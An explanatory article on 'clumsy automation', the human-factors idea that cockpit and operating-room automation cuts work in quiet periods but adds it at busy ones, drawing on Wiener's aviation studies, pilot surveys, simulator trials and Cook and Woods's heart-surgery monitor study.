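# Clumsy automation: when automation adds work at the busiest moments

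## What clumsy automation means and where the idea came from

Clumsy automation is automation that reduces people's workload in quiet periods and increases it in demanding ones. Suppose a computer is flying an airliner along a route the pilots entered before departure, and air traffic control assigns a different runway shortly before landing. The computer has done most of the steering for hours, but now the pilots have to reprogram it and check the result while slowing the aircraft, answering the controller and preparing to land. Earl Wiener, a professor at the University of Miami who studied airline crews for NASA, named this pattern in the late 1980s. Other researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have since described it in operating rooms and on ships.

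### Workload, tempo and the glass cockpit

Workload here means the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to what that person can handle at the time. Typing a line into a computer is trivial for a pilot over the middle of an ocean but may be too much on final approach. Tempo is how fast events happen and decisions have to be made. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe skilled work in risky settings as moving between slow and high-tempo periods. People largely set their own pace in slow periods, but outside events set it when the tempo is high. Mistakes then have worse consequences, and people need to think more carefully but have less time to do so.

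The glass cockpit is a flight deck with computer-generated displays and computer-managed flight. *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) dates its spread to the 1980s, beginning with the Boeing 767 and 757. Part of its appeal was that it promised to lower workload enough for two pilots to fly a large jet without a flight engineer. A presidential task force accepted two-pilot crews in 1981. Two people instead of three would therefore have to handle any work the computers added at a busy moment.

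The flight management system (FMS), the computer at the center of such a cockpit, flies a route the pilots have typed in. Sarter and Woods describe two main ways to use it. Pilots can enter a whole sequence of targets through a keyboard unit, and the FMS then follows the path without further help. This suits cruise, where plans seldom change. Near an airport, where plans often change, pilots can instead dial single targets for speed, heading, altitude or rate of descent on a separate panel and select a matching mode. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and which targets it follows. Some modes also change without any action by the crew, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude. So the pilots must choose a level of automation, give it instructions, and keep track of what it is doing from indications in several parts of the cockpit. Interaction work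 is this work of instructing, checking and correcting the automation.

### Wiener's doubts, and a name for them

Two reports from the US Congress, in 1977 and 1980, listed cockpit automation as a safety problem for the coming decade, though nobody was certain what the problem was. In 1979 NASA's Ames Research Center assigned the question to Wiener and the NASA researcher Renwick Curry. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Curry argued that engineers could by then automate almost any cockpit function, and that the open question was whether they should. They doubted that automating a function always made the whole system safer, and suspected that flight-deck automation had already passed the optimal level.

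They saw benefits in automation. They credited an automatic ground-proximity alarm with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, and they expected large fuel savings. They worried mostly about equipment failures, false alarms, poor monitoring and fading skill. One of their diagrams puts high workload and fatigue at the manual end of the scale, and boredom, complacency and eroded competence at the automated end. In that diagram, more automation means less work, and the danger is having too little to do.

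In one of their 15 design guidelines, Wiener and Curry wrote that designers should keep peak levels of task demand from becoming excessive. Pilots rank monitoring below tasks that events force on them, so an overloaded pilot stops monitoring. Wiener and Curry added that a computer has great difficulty sensing when its user is overloaded, which leaves the pilot to decide when to call on it for help. The guideline is about peak workload, while most discussion of workload reduction was about the total. It does not include the later, more specific claim that automation which lowers the total can itself raise the peak.

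That claim came after field studies of crews in the new aircraft. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years with Boeing 757 crews at two airlines, who liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload. Wiener's workshop summary of these findings, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, explained that the new cockpits required less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Workload could go up or down, and pilots had less time to look outside near airports. This mixed result is useless as an average, but it starts to make sense when we look at when the work rises and when it falls.

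It is unclear which work first used the phrase "clumsy automation". Sarter and Woods credit both Wiener's chapter "Cockpit automation", in a 1988 volume he edited with David Nagel, and the 1989 report on the 757. The chapter is the likelier source because it is earlier, although the 757 study had been collecting pilots' answers since 1986. The report's abstract does not contain the phrase. Nobody seems to dispute that Wiener coined it. The term had a ready audience. In Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws*, a NASA co-worker recalls that Wiener would publish a paper and 25 people would write theses on the topic.

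### From the cockpit to a general pattern

From 1990 on, David Woods, Nadine Sarter and the physician Richard Cook, at Ohio State University, took the idea beyond aviation. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* applied it to heart surgery, using observations of a new computer system in a group of operating rooms. In an essay that opens the 1993 report by Sarter and Woods, Woods found the same problem wherever people use computers to manage a risky process, from space mission control to chemical plants. He wrote that much of the technology makes new demands on its users, and that these demands tend to come when the work is faster or more critical.

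The wording is broader than Wiener's idea in two ways. First, it includes criticality, which depends on how serious an error would be and does not always rise with tempo. A surgeon, for example, may perform the most dangerous step of an operation slowly. Second, Woods left out the relief in quiet periods. Sarter and Woods include it in their definition later in the same report, where clumsy automation creates or worsens bottlenecks in busy, event-driven operations, while "its benefits tend to occur during routine, low workload situations". This fuller definition is the better one to test because it covers both high and low workload.

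Sarter and Woods also treat clumsy automation as poor coordination between person and machine. A good human colleague takes on more when a partner is overloaded. By that standard, automation should help most in busy periods, and total hours of labor saved are a poor way to judge it. Sarter and Woods also conclude that weak displays and gaps in the user's understanding may do no visible harm until the situation becomes difficult or unusual, so a trial in routine conditions will tend to miss these problems.

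In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) devoted a chapter to what they called the clumsy use of computer technology. They chose a phrase that blames the way people apply computers rather than the computers themselves. Their simplest example is the alarm clock. Someone setting an old dial clock may be a few minutes out, while a digital clock lets them get the minute right but be wrong by exactly twelve hours. Woods and colleagues used the example to argue that designers should work out the new kinds of error in advance, not that people should reject digital clocks or new technology in general.

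Woods and colleagues called clumsy use a "design error" because it creates conditions in which operators will predictably go wrong. They asked for the same charity toward designers as toward operators. A designer may not know how a feature affects the people who use it, or may never hear from them. Designers short of time and money are tempted to build in every option and leave trainers and users to make the system workable. Woods and colleagues also found that many design choices had been made by default, since people built whatever their software tools made easy. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, similarly blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than "overautomation".

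If this diagnosis is right, the remedy is to redesign the automation, since removing it would lose real benefits. But the broader formulation is hard to test because nearly any complaint about a computer can count as clumsy use, so it helps to split it into separate conditions.

### Three conditions, and what would count against them

**Relief in quiet periods.** To count as clumsy, automation has to reduce work when people have little to do. A device that adds work at all times is burdensome, but not clumsy in this sense. The condition isn't met if workload in quiet periods stays level or rises, perhaps because watching a display for hours is tiring. The condition also assumes there is a quiet period. Wiener and colleagues mention an airline that ordered a small jet without an FMS, chiefly because it required too much eyes-down time in the cockpit and gave no "payback" on short flights.

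To show that automation adds work in busy periods, a study must find that interacting with it takes more work than it saves at that moment, compared with the same events and less automated equipment. Pilots being busy near the runway doesn't prove this, because landings were busy long before computers. Many pilots told Wiener and colleagues that they had never been so busy in their lives, which is suggestive but doesn't supply the comparison. The pilots as a group split evenly on workload, and the 1999 report still called the question open. Equal or lower workload in the automated cockpit, under the same pressure, would count against the claim.

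Any extra work is optional if users can drop the automation without trouble whenever the pace picks up. Sarter and Woods found that pilots do "escape" from the keyboard to the simpler panel when time is short. But pilots easily lose track of modes and targets as they move between levels of automation, and they mostly do this during climb and descent.

Automation counts as clumsy only if the extra work comes from how people designed it and fitted it to the job. The most direct evidence would be a redesign that lowers busy-period workload for the same crew facing the same events. If better training, more staff or different instructions from air traffic control removed the extra work without a change to the device, the design would be at most part of the cause.

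This is probably the hardest of the conditions to establish. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, define clumsy automation as making easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, and their shipping example shows the difficulty. Automation lightens work on the open ocean, so owners cut the crew, and the smaller crew then finds port work harder. The staffing decision adds to the work in port, while the equipment itself may add nothing. Woods and colleagues counted everyone involved in developing and fielding a technology as a designer, and the ship qualifies under that broad definition but not under a narrower one. Lee and Seppelt also point out that operators hand tasks to automation more willingly when workload is low than when it is high, and that misplaced trust makes the pattern worse, so some of the clumsiness may come from how people adapt to a device.

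### Related problems that are easy to confuse with it

The most closely related idea comes from the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who published "Ironies of automation" in 1983. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), her first irony was that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator becomes. An unskilled operator would not know what to look for when monitoring and would be useless when they had to take over. Lee and Seppelt add Bainbridge's observation that designers leave people the tasks that proved too hard to automate. Bainbridge asked what work remains for people and whether they can still do it, whereas Wiener asked when automation creates work. Either problem can occur without the other. Bainbridge's irony applies when a plant runs untouched for a year and then breaks down in front of an unpracticed operator. Automation is clumsy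 when a pilot in full practice has to retype a route on approach, even if the computer works perfectly.

An automation surprise is a moment when automation does something its users did not expect. Wiener summed this up in three questions that pilots ask about the computer: what it is doing, why it did that, and what it will do next. Surprises can happen in the calmest part of a flight. Sarter and Woods describe pilots in cruise who forgot to set a lower altitude and then wondered why the aircraft did not start descending when it should have. A pilot who is never surprised by the FMS can still run out of time to program it.

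Complacency means trusting automation too much and no longer checking it. After the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite position signal, the crew spent more than 24 hours following an electronic chart that wrongly showed them on course, until the ship ran aground. In Lee and Seppelt's account, a burst of work from the navigation system played no part in the accident. Loss of skill develops even more slowly. In 1980 Wiener and Curry passed on reports from instructors that copilots coming off highly automated jets had lost some of their skill, but by 1999 Wiener and colleagues knew of only one study that demonstrated the loss. Clumsy automation can trouble even a fully skilled pilot on the first day with a new system.

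Accidents often involve more than one of these problems. In December 1995 an American Airlines 757 hit a mountain on its way into Cali, Colombia. Wiener and colleagues describe a crew that accepted a late change of runway, had no clear picture of its position or plan for the approach, and relied on the automation when hand flying and basic instruments would have been enough. The late change suggests clumsy automation and the reliance on automation suggests complacency, but we can't tell from the crash alone how much each contributed.

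## How automation moves work into the busiest moments

The crew at Cali accepted a new runway late in the descent, and late runway changes are a good example of how interaction work builds up. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary incident reports from pilots in the United States. Its *Air Carrier In-Close Approach Change (ICAC) Events* (2007) reviews 313 air carrier reports, going back to 1996, in which a late change of arrival, approach or runway led to an incident. The review covers only changes that went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often late changes cause trouble, but it includes pilots' own accounts of how the trouble develops.

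### A runway change, step by step

Suppose two pilots are descending toward a large airport while the FMS flies the route they entered earlier. The controller assigns them a different runway. One pilot reads the instruction back, and they have to decide how to carry it out. They can take a few seconds to dial in a heading and an altitude for the next few miles, or they can retype the route so that the FMS can fly the rest of the approach. Often they have to dial at once and retype soon after.

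Retyping means finding the new approach on the keyboard unit, selecting it, removing what remains of the old one and closing any gap in the route. Curry (1985), in *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, analyzed 102 questionnaires from Boeing 767 pilots at three airlines soon after the aircraft entered service. Twenty pilots complained that the computer responded too slowly, usually referring to last-minute changes near an airport. One wanted to be able to clear the old approach in a single step. More than a decade later, pilots described similar difficulties to ASRS. A Boeing 737 first officer approaching Las Vegas reset the computer for another runway and got overlapping route information. By the time the first officer had sorted it out, the aircraft had passed a waypoint and missed a turn.

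Then someone has to check the result. The captain of a Falcon 20 business jet reported to ASRS that the FMS would not load an arrival into Los Angeles until the crew picked a runway. No controller had assigned one yet, so the crew guessed 25 Right. When a controller gave them 24 Right instead, the first officer changed the runway and said so. Within about a minute the captain began checking the altitude limits and saw that the path leading to the runway was still the one for 25 Right. At about the same time, the controller noticed that the aircraft seemed to be heading for the wrong runway.

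The crew also has to watch the modes. The magazine AeroSafety World (2010) described crews who reprogrammed the FMS after a runway change and missed that the descent mode had changed, or that the altitude limits along the route had disappeared. In the magazine's survey of about 275 pilots at one US airline, 54 percent said they deliberately checked the mode after nearly every such change, while about one in seven did so less than half the time. Pilots may well check less often than they reported, since people tend to overstate their diligence.

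All of this comes on top of flying the approach, talking to controllers and looking outside. One regional-jet pilot bound for Dallas/Fort Worth was retyping entries in the FMS, dealing with a broken speed knob and working the radio, and did not think to look outside until just before landing. The crew landed on a runway parallel to the assigned one and did not realize it until they had turned off the runway.

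In cruise, the same computer requires almost no work. The pilots occasionally compare their position and fuel with the plan. If a controller offers a shortcut, one pilot can type it in while the other watches, and they usually have many minutes to notice a typing mistake before it matters.

### Why the extra work clusters

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use what they call the escalation principle to explain why interaction work falls in busy periods. When there is more trouble or events arrive faster, people have to monitor, communicate and decide more, and any work that comes with using a computer increases too. On an approach, for example, a runway change makes the pilots busy and also makes the stored route wrong. The FMS saves work only while the plan holds, so the pilots have to give it new instructions just when they have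 other things to do.

Those instructions have to be exact. A copilot who hears that the runway has changed can work out most of what follows, but the FMS accepts only the right entry in the right format. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times when the FMS had surprised them and modes they did not understand. The 135 replies included 54 reports about data entry. Pilots were then using three slightly different versions of the FMS software, which required different formats for the same entry. Typically, a pilot would enter a new altitude limit during the approach and the computer would reject it with the message "Invalid Entry", which did not help the pilot find the right format. Pilots were often short of time when this happened, and in some cases it contributed to an altitude violation.

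A single software version would have prevented many of these 54 reports, so they are partly evidence of poor fleet management. But the formats also differed in cruise, where pilots had time to try again.

The FMS also gives weak feedback about what it is doing. In the same survey, 28 reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most often, the aircraft was climbing or descending at a rate the pilots had set, its speed drifted out of the target range, and the system switched to another mode. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically. In six other reports, pilots had been unable to get out of approach mode. One crew on final approach had to level off and turn 90 degrees to make room for other traffic. They tried two other modes without success, then turned off all the automatic flight systems.

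Checking the other pilot's inputs takes more effort with a keyboard than with dials. *The Human Factors of FMS Usage in the Terminal Area* (Lee, Sanford and Slattery, 1997) points out that in an older cockpit, one pilot can see the other reach for a control and turn it. Typing gives no such cue, so the pilot who is flying has to ask what has changed or look down at the screen, which takes attention the pilot may not have. *Management of Multiple Tasks* (Chou and Funk) describes in-flight programming as a new function that is especially demanding during the approach, when just flying the aircraft already taxes the pilot.

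Sarter and Woods's survey results are a good guide to the kinds of problems that occur, but not to how often they occur, because only 15 percent of the pilots replied, the survey focused on surprises and confusing modes, and it had no comparison group in older aircraft. Curry came closer to measuring when the work occurs. He asked the 767 pilots whether the FMS required little or no button-pushing in flight below 18,000 feet, and 79 percent disagreed.

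### A simple model of the trade

A rough formula helps to keep track of these effects:

workload = manual work − work saved + interaction work

"Manual work" means the work the pilots would have to do without the automation, and "work saved" means the part the automation takes over. The table uses invented numbers on an arbitrary scale.

| Phase | Manual work | Work saved | Interaction work | Workload with automation |
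|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise (90 minutes) | 30 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Approach (10 minutes) | 70 | 10 | 35 | 95 |

Without automation, the time-weighted average is (90 × 30 + 10 × 70) / 100 = 34. With automation, it is (90 × 15 + 10 × 95) / 100 = 23. So the average falls by about a third while the peak rises from 70 to 95. If these pilots could handle at most 80, they could manage the whole flight by hand but would exceed their limit during the automated approach.

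The average is misleading because cruise lasts nine times as long as the approach. Saving 15 points for 90 minutes lowers the average much more than adding 25 points for 10 minutes raises it. Workload on the approach could rise to 205, almost three times the manual figure, before the average got back to 34. The approach figure of 95 is also an average. If the pilots did all their reprogramming in the first five minutes of the approach, workload would be 130 for those five minutes and 60 for the rest.

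This may help explain why Curry's pilots gave mixed answers. Forty-seven percent agreed that automation reduces overall workload, and 36 percent disagreed. Yet 53 percent also agreed that automation does not reduce overall workload, because there is more to monitor. A pilot thinking of the whole flight could correctly give a different answer from one thinking of the last ten minutes.

The formula is a simplification, because real tasks don't just add up. A pilot can listen to the radio while steering but can't look at a keyboard and out of the window at once, and two pilots can divide the work. The formula is still good enough for sorting the remedies by the term they change.

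### Reducing interaction work

The quickest remedy is to switch to a simpler mode when the plan changes and let the autopilot keep steering. With the invented numbers, cutting interaction work on the approach from 35 to 5 would lower workload to 65, slightly below manual flying. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulator, where ten airline crews rated workload lowest with the ordinary autopilot, higher for hand flying and highest with the FMS.

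The designers of the 767 told Curry that they had included features that let pilots respond to a controller immediately and leave the retyping for later. But Curry saw nobody teach this explicitly in ground school, simulator sessions or training flights. He suspected that the designers' advice had not reached the pilots, although he acknowledged that instructors might have tried the technique and found it inadequate.

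Pilots can also prepare early, which moves interaction work from the approach to cruise, when they have capacity to spare. This works if they guess the runway correctly. The Falcon crew prepared early but guessed wrong, so they had to find and remove the old path. Some aircraft can store a second flight plan, but the crew still has to guess what to put in it. Earlier notice from controllers would help more. According to NASA ASRS, controllers know that runway changes cause problems and are reluctant to issue them, but traffic at a busy airport can change from minute to minute.

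Clearer displays would reduce the work of checking. Cockpits of the time often showed a mode's name in one place and its target in another. Curry suggested putting them together, so that pilots would see at a glance that the throttles were holding 250 knots and the elevator 10,000 feet. The 767 already had one display of the kind he favored, an arc on the map marking where the aircraft would reach the selected altitude, so pilots didn't have to calculate whether they would meet an altitude limit. Sarter and Woods wanted displays to go further and bring together what the FMS has done, is doing and will do next. Neither Curry nor Sarter and Woods tested whether their proposals lowered workload during a late change.

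Written procedures are cheaper than new displays. AeroSafety World reported that pilots gave similar answers about checking the automation when their airline's manual had clear instructions, and widely varying answers when it had few. Each required check adds a little work interacting with the automation, but occasionally catches an error before it causes much more work.

### Switching the automation off

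Curry also flew in the cockpit on about 40 ordinary airline flight segments. When the automation did something unexpected, a few pilots turned the autopilot off, flew by hand and re-engaged the systems. In at least six other cases, the pilot tried to fix the problem by changing modes or entering new values, which either did not help right away or made things worse. The pilot seemed less sure of the situation with each new entry. Curry traced this habit to training, in which the instructor's job was to make sure students could operate the automatic equipment.

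He concluded that many pilots needed "turn it off" training. A pilot who switches everything off returns to a known condition, flying by hand, and can then turn the systems back on one at a time. One instructor told new captains to think of the automation as a crew member who was new to the airplane, and to take over whenever they would take over from that person.

In the formula, switching off the automation removes both the work of interacting with it and the work it saves. In the invented example, this lowers workload from 95 to 70 on approach but would double it from 15 to 30 in cruise. So pilots have to judge whether the automation adds more work than it saves when they are already busy.

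The captain of a 767 approaching San Francisco switched off the autopilot when a controller moved the flight to the parallel runway and gave it a lower altitude. The other pilot had to set up the panel and look for the new radio frequency. The aircraft sank almost 300 feet below its assigned altitude and slightly overshot the new approach path. The pilot who reported the incident believed that keeping the autopilot on would have prevented it.

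Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing for pilots to learn was when to switch the automation off, but that teaching the automation took more time than they had. In the AeroSafety World survey, only 40 percent of pilots said that when they had fallen "behind the airplane", they switched it off more than 60 percent of the time. Given the San Francisco case, it is hard to say how often they should.

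### Automation that adapts to workload

With all of these remedies, pilots still have to notice that they are overloaded and respond. Adaptive automation is meant to do this for them by taking over tasks when estimated workload is too high and handing them back when it is too low. If it worked, it would save the most work when manual work was greatest, the reverse of clumsy automation.

Overload is still difficult to sense, as Wiener and Curry warned in 1980. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible for now to base reliable decisions about automation on noisy signals such as heart rate and pupil size. In their US Army study, they instead calculated workload from the tasks. Twenty-four Army aviators used a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks: responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a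 moving circle on target and managing fuel. A computer model gave every combination of task demands a workload score. When the score crossed an upper limit, the system chose the task whose automation would reduce workload the most.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff. In the other two, the aviators saw only the automation switches. Vogl and colleagues also varied who controlled the handoffs. The system either suggested a change and let the aviator decide (a voluntary handoff) or made the change itself, which the aviator could not override (a forced handoff).

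Vogl and colleagues report that the extra panel raised workload (p = .002) and that the handoff method by itself had no significant effect on it. They recommend voluntary handoffs with the panel hidden by default. The finding about the panel is doubtful, however. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed between conditions, and the effect came mainly from the scores for multitasking efficiency and the warning-light task. In the published averages, both scores were better with the panel. Multitasking efficiency, for example, was 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it, which means lower workload with the panel under the study's own scoring rule. The aviators' scores for anticipating events were also higher with the panel, although Vogl and colleagues conclude the opposite. Unless the table of averages contains an error, the panel seems to have helped.

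The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Aviators scored 0.85 and 0.82 on questions about their understanding of the situation when they made the switch themselves, against 0.70 and 0.57 when the system did. Part of this advantage may come from the questions themselves, since one asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people are likely to remember tasks they automated themselves. A more basic limitation is that all four sessions used adaptive automation, so the study can't show whether it reduced workload at busy moments compared with ordinary automation or none.

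Switching also adds work. A suggestion is one more thing to read and decide on when time is short. A forced handoff removes the decision, but the aviator then has to find out what has changed. By one eye-tracking measure, while the automation was running the fuel task, aviators spent about 26 percent of their viewing time on it under forced handoffs and about 13 percent under voluntary ones. Watching a task that the automation has taken over is interaction work too.

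## What studies of pilots and anesthesiologists found

A study can show that automation is clumsy only by comparing workload with and without the automation, separately for quiet and busy periods. Most studies of pilots and anesthesiologists made only part of this comparison. Surveys measured workload in general, and simulator studies tended to report one result for a whole flight.

### Surveys of 757 pilots

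In 1986 and 1987 Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots to rate 36 statements about cockpit automation. One was that automation does not reduce total workload, because there is more to monitor. The pilots split almost evenly between agreeing and disagreeing. Most of them were flying their first automated airplane, but by the second round half had at least 1,100 hours in it, so the split was probably not just a first reaction.

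Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, repeated part of the survey in the fall of 1998. They sent 16 statements, 15 of them from Wiener's list, to 2,909 pilots who flew the 757 or 767 for another large US airline, and received 562 usable replies. The workload statement averaged 2.69 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so these pilots leaned toward the view that automation does reduce total workload. They still split into two groups, but less sharply than Wiener's pilots had.

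Neither version of the statement distinguishes quiet periods from busy ones, so a pilot could truthfully disagree with it and still find the approach harder with the FMS.

Another statement, closer to interaction work, was that pilots spent more time setting up and managing the automation than they would spend hand-flying or using a plain autopilot. Responses averaged a near-neutral 3.17 but again split into two camps. The larger camp agreed, whereas in Wiener's survey the larger one had disagreed. This is surprising, because the 1998 pilots had more than twice as much experience with automated aircraft and were more positive about them on most other statements. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that the airlines may have had different policies, or that denser traffic may have forced pilots to reprogram the computer more often in flight. Only the second explanation would point to clumsy automation,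 and we can't tell from the answers which is right, because the statement also covers programming before departure.

Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft rejected the workload statement more strongly, while pilots with more total flying hours tended to accept it. Hutchins and colleagues think that pilots gradually find better ways to use the automation, and they had watched pilots teach each other tricks in the cockpit. But they surveyed each pilot only once, and the same correlation would appear without any learning if pilots who disliked the 757 moved to other aircraft.

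Captains were also less convinced than first officers that automation saved work, with averages of 2.85 and 2.56. Hutchins and colleagues suggest this is because captains have more duties that automation does not affect. But captains had also flown far more hours, so the survey could not separate the effect of rank from that of experience.

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a draft from a later project by the same team, gives a reason to be careful with all such surveys. The researchers interviewed pilots at a different airline who were starting training on the Airbus A320. Pilots who had never flown an automated airplane voiced the same concerns as those who had, so survey answers may partly reflect what pilots hear from each other. The researchers used the interviews to predict whether the answers to ten of the survey statements would form one group or two, and they were right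 about nine, including the workload statement. However, they had already seen the survey results, which makes the correct predictions weaker support.

### Simulator comparisons

*The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* compares airline crews flying the same simulated flight in two versions of the DC-9: the traditional DC-9-30 and the MD-88, which has a glass cockpit. Differences in performance were generally small, but all of them favored the older aircraft. The two groups made errors of similar severity, but the MD-88 crews rated their workload higher.

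This comparison is more useful than a survey because it sets an automated cockpit against a less automated one on the same mission. It is evidence against any simple claim that glass cockpits reduce work. But the workload result does not separate cruise from approach, so the higher workload could mean that the MD-88 added work at the busiest moments, or just that it was more work throughout. The crews may also have differed in ways unrelated to the equipment.

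Thornton (1992), in *The Effects of Automation and Task Difficulty on Crew Coordination*, instead varied the automation within each crew. Twenty-four two-person crews each flew a simulator with and without an autopilot. Some crews flew in wind and turbulence and others did not. They also had to solve problems during a mission built around a tornado disaster.

Crews reported less workload with the autopilot, but it improved only one of three measures of flying accuracy (altitude, course and timing). In the difficult conditions, crews also solved problems less well with the autopilot than when they flew by hand, even though the autopilot should have left them more time to think.

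Clumsy automation does not explain this well, because the crews did not report that the autopilot added work. Thornton found that automation changed how often and how well crew members coordinated, which may be part of the reason. Her results show that lower workload does not guarantee better performance.

Thornton's experiment is also a limited test of Wiener's claim. Turbulence makes an aircraft harder to fly by hand, so an autopilot saves more work. But turbulence does not make the autopilot's instructions out of date, as a runway change does with a route stored in an FMS. Thornton compared easy and difficult flights, not quiet and busy periods within a flight, and the difficult flights did not necessarily require more interaction with the automation.

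The difference between an autopilot and an FMS probably explains much of the apparent conflict between these simulator studies. Lee, Sanford and Slattery's finding that crews rated the FMS as more work than the autopilot fits this explanation. The amount of automation in a cockpit may matter less than the work the crew must do to redirect it.

### A new monitor in heart surgery

The most detailed account of clumsy automation comes from the operating room. Richard Cook, David Woods and two colleagues at Ohio State University watched a hospital introduce a computerized patient monitor for heart surgery. Their first report, from 1990, appears in NASA's *Fourth Annual Workshop on Space Operations Applications and Research (SOAR '90)* (1991). *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (Cook and Woods, 1996) gives a fuller analysis of 22 heart and chest operations, most of which used a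 heart-lung machine.

The new monitor replaced several devices with one screen. It organized the displays automatically, calculated values from the measurements and kept a record of trends. A physician observed the anesthesiologists from the first day of use and recorded what they did, who used the monitor and what else was happening.

Setting up the monitor required going through at least seven major menu branches and pressing 20 to 60 keys. The menus appeared one line at a time at the bottom of the screen. This work came as the patient entered the operating room, when anesthesiologists were already at their busiest, so technologists did it for them. The system sometimes crashed during an operation, and someone then had to repeat the whole setup at a critical time.

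The displays also added work. By default, the monitor showed each signal in its own narrow strip, without a scale. Anesthesiologists wanted a scaled graph of blood pressure, so they all called one up immediately and worked to keep it on the screen throughout the operation. The monitor also showed blood pressure as numbers, but these were averages that lagged 20 to 30 seconds behind the graph. Sudden changes are fairly common in heart surgery, and the anesthesiologists relied on the graph to catch them.

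Anesthesiologists also needed to measure cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute. When they opened the window for this measurement, the monitor removed the blood pressure graph, but at critical times they needed both. The old equipment had shown both at once because each had its own device. With the new monitor, they had to switch back and forth, and each measurement of cardiac output took considerably longer.

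Cook and Woods concluded that the new physical and mental burdens tended to concentrate at times of high demand, a pattern they called the characteristic feature of clumsy automation. The details support this conclusion, since the setup coincided with the patient's arrival and the conflict between the two windows mattered most when the patient's condition could change quickly.

The evidence for the other parts of the definition is thinner. The observer recorded activities, not workload ratings, and began on the day the new monitor arrived, so there were no matching observations of the old equipment. The study also doesn't show how much work the monitor saved in quiet periods. The NASA workshop paper claims only that the system had "some characteristics" of clumsy automation.

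It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from automation itself. The crashes were a reliability problem, and a faster sensor might have fixed the slow measurements. The disappearing graph is better evidence of a problem with automation, because the computer managed the screen automatically in a way that conflicted with the work. A designer could have removed that burden by keeping both displays visible.

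### How staff adapted the monitor and their work

The anesthesiologists and technicians adapted to these problems, and Cook and Woods call their adaptations tailoring. In system tailoring, people change the device or the equipment around it, while in task tailoring they change how they work.

Keeping the old monitors was a form of system tailoring. Anesthesiologists used these simpler devices to track the heart's electrical activity, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide while connecting the patient to the new system, and kept using them during the operation. Over time, they began to attach some of the new sensors earlier, but they still relied on the old heart monitor when the observations ended. The old devices served as backups and preserved a familiar way of working.

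The staff also had to work around the blood pressure graph, which covered part of the screen. In most heart operations, it happened to cover only the strips that showed the same pressures and the cardiac output. In some lung operations, which required only one pressure sensor, it covered other signals that the anesthesiologist needed. The staff first tried moving those signals to the top of the screen, but this separated blood pressure from the heart trace, and surgeons and anesthesiologists were used to seeing the two together. The technicians then plugged in extra pressure modules that were not connected to the patient. The computer reserved strips for these modules, and the graph covered those empty strips instead of the useful ones.

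Pilots have used similar tricks. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* mentions an Australian survey of pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, some of whom entered made-up data to get the automation to process their requests.

The clearest example of task tailoring involved the two competing windows. At first, anesthesiologists often left the cardiac output window open long after they finished with it, which hid the blood pressure graph. Once they understood the trade-off, they learned to switch between the windows at suitable moments. This reduced the risk of missing a pressure change but added a routine they had not needed before.

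Tailoring makes clumsy automation harder to detect. Someone who visited the operating room a few months later might have seen a system running smoothly and missed the extra work needed to keep it running. Delegation can also hide work. When a technologist sets up the monitor, the anesthesiologist's workload may stay the same even though the team has more to do.

The same adaptations can help designers. Anesthesiologists' efforts to keep the blood pressure graph visible showed that they needed to compare signals that the computer displayed one after another. Cook and his colleagues argued that studying such adaptations could uncover habits of reading and combining information.

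### Electronic records that added no measurable work

Anesthesiologists keep a detailed record of each operation, and a computer can do much of this automatically. The 1990 paper on the heart surgery monitor gives this record-keeping as an example of automation that mainly benefits the organization, not the person operating it. If so, an electronic system could easily add work for anesthesiologists without helping them much.

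Weinger, Herndon and Gaba studied 20 heart bypass operations for *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography on task distribution*. They randomly chose whether the senior resident giving the anesthesia would keep records electronically or by hand, with ten operations in each group. A trained observer recorded the resident's activities in 32 categories, from the start of anesthesia until the heart-lung machine took over. Residents and observers rated workload at random intervals of 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers also calculated workload from the number of tasks per minute and how demanding each task was. To measure alertness, they timed how quickly residents noticed an alarm light.

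Unlike the pilot surveys, this trial covered both a busy period and a quieter one. Residents reported higher workload before placing the patient's breathing tube than afterward. They also took longer to notice the light, averaging 57 seconds before the tube was placed and 31 seconds afterward. Yet Weinger and colleagues found no significant difference between electronic and handwritten records in workload or alertness. With only ten operations in each group, they could have missed a small difference but would probably have detected a large one.

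The reason is probably that record keeping can wait. In 16 of the 20 operations, no one wrote in the record until the breathing tube was in place. Residents put off writing while they were busy, so the computer could save them little work then. Once things were calmer, residents with electronic records spent less time on record keeping and more time watching the monitors and talking with the supervising physician.

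Automation can be used in demanding work without being clumsy. The record keeper handled a task that people could already postpone, and it apparently did not require much attention at the wrong time. With the heart surgery monitor, by contrast, anesthesiologists needed the displays immediately and could not postpone the work of arranging them.

The same trial did find a technology that increased workload. Some residents used an ultrasound probe in the patient's esophagus to view the heart. While using it, they had a higher calculated workload than during other monitoring or record keeping, and they took longer to notice the alarm light.

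### Workload while automation works, and performance after it fails

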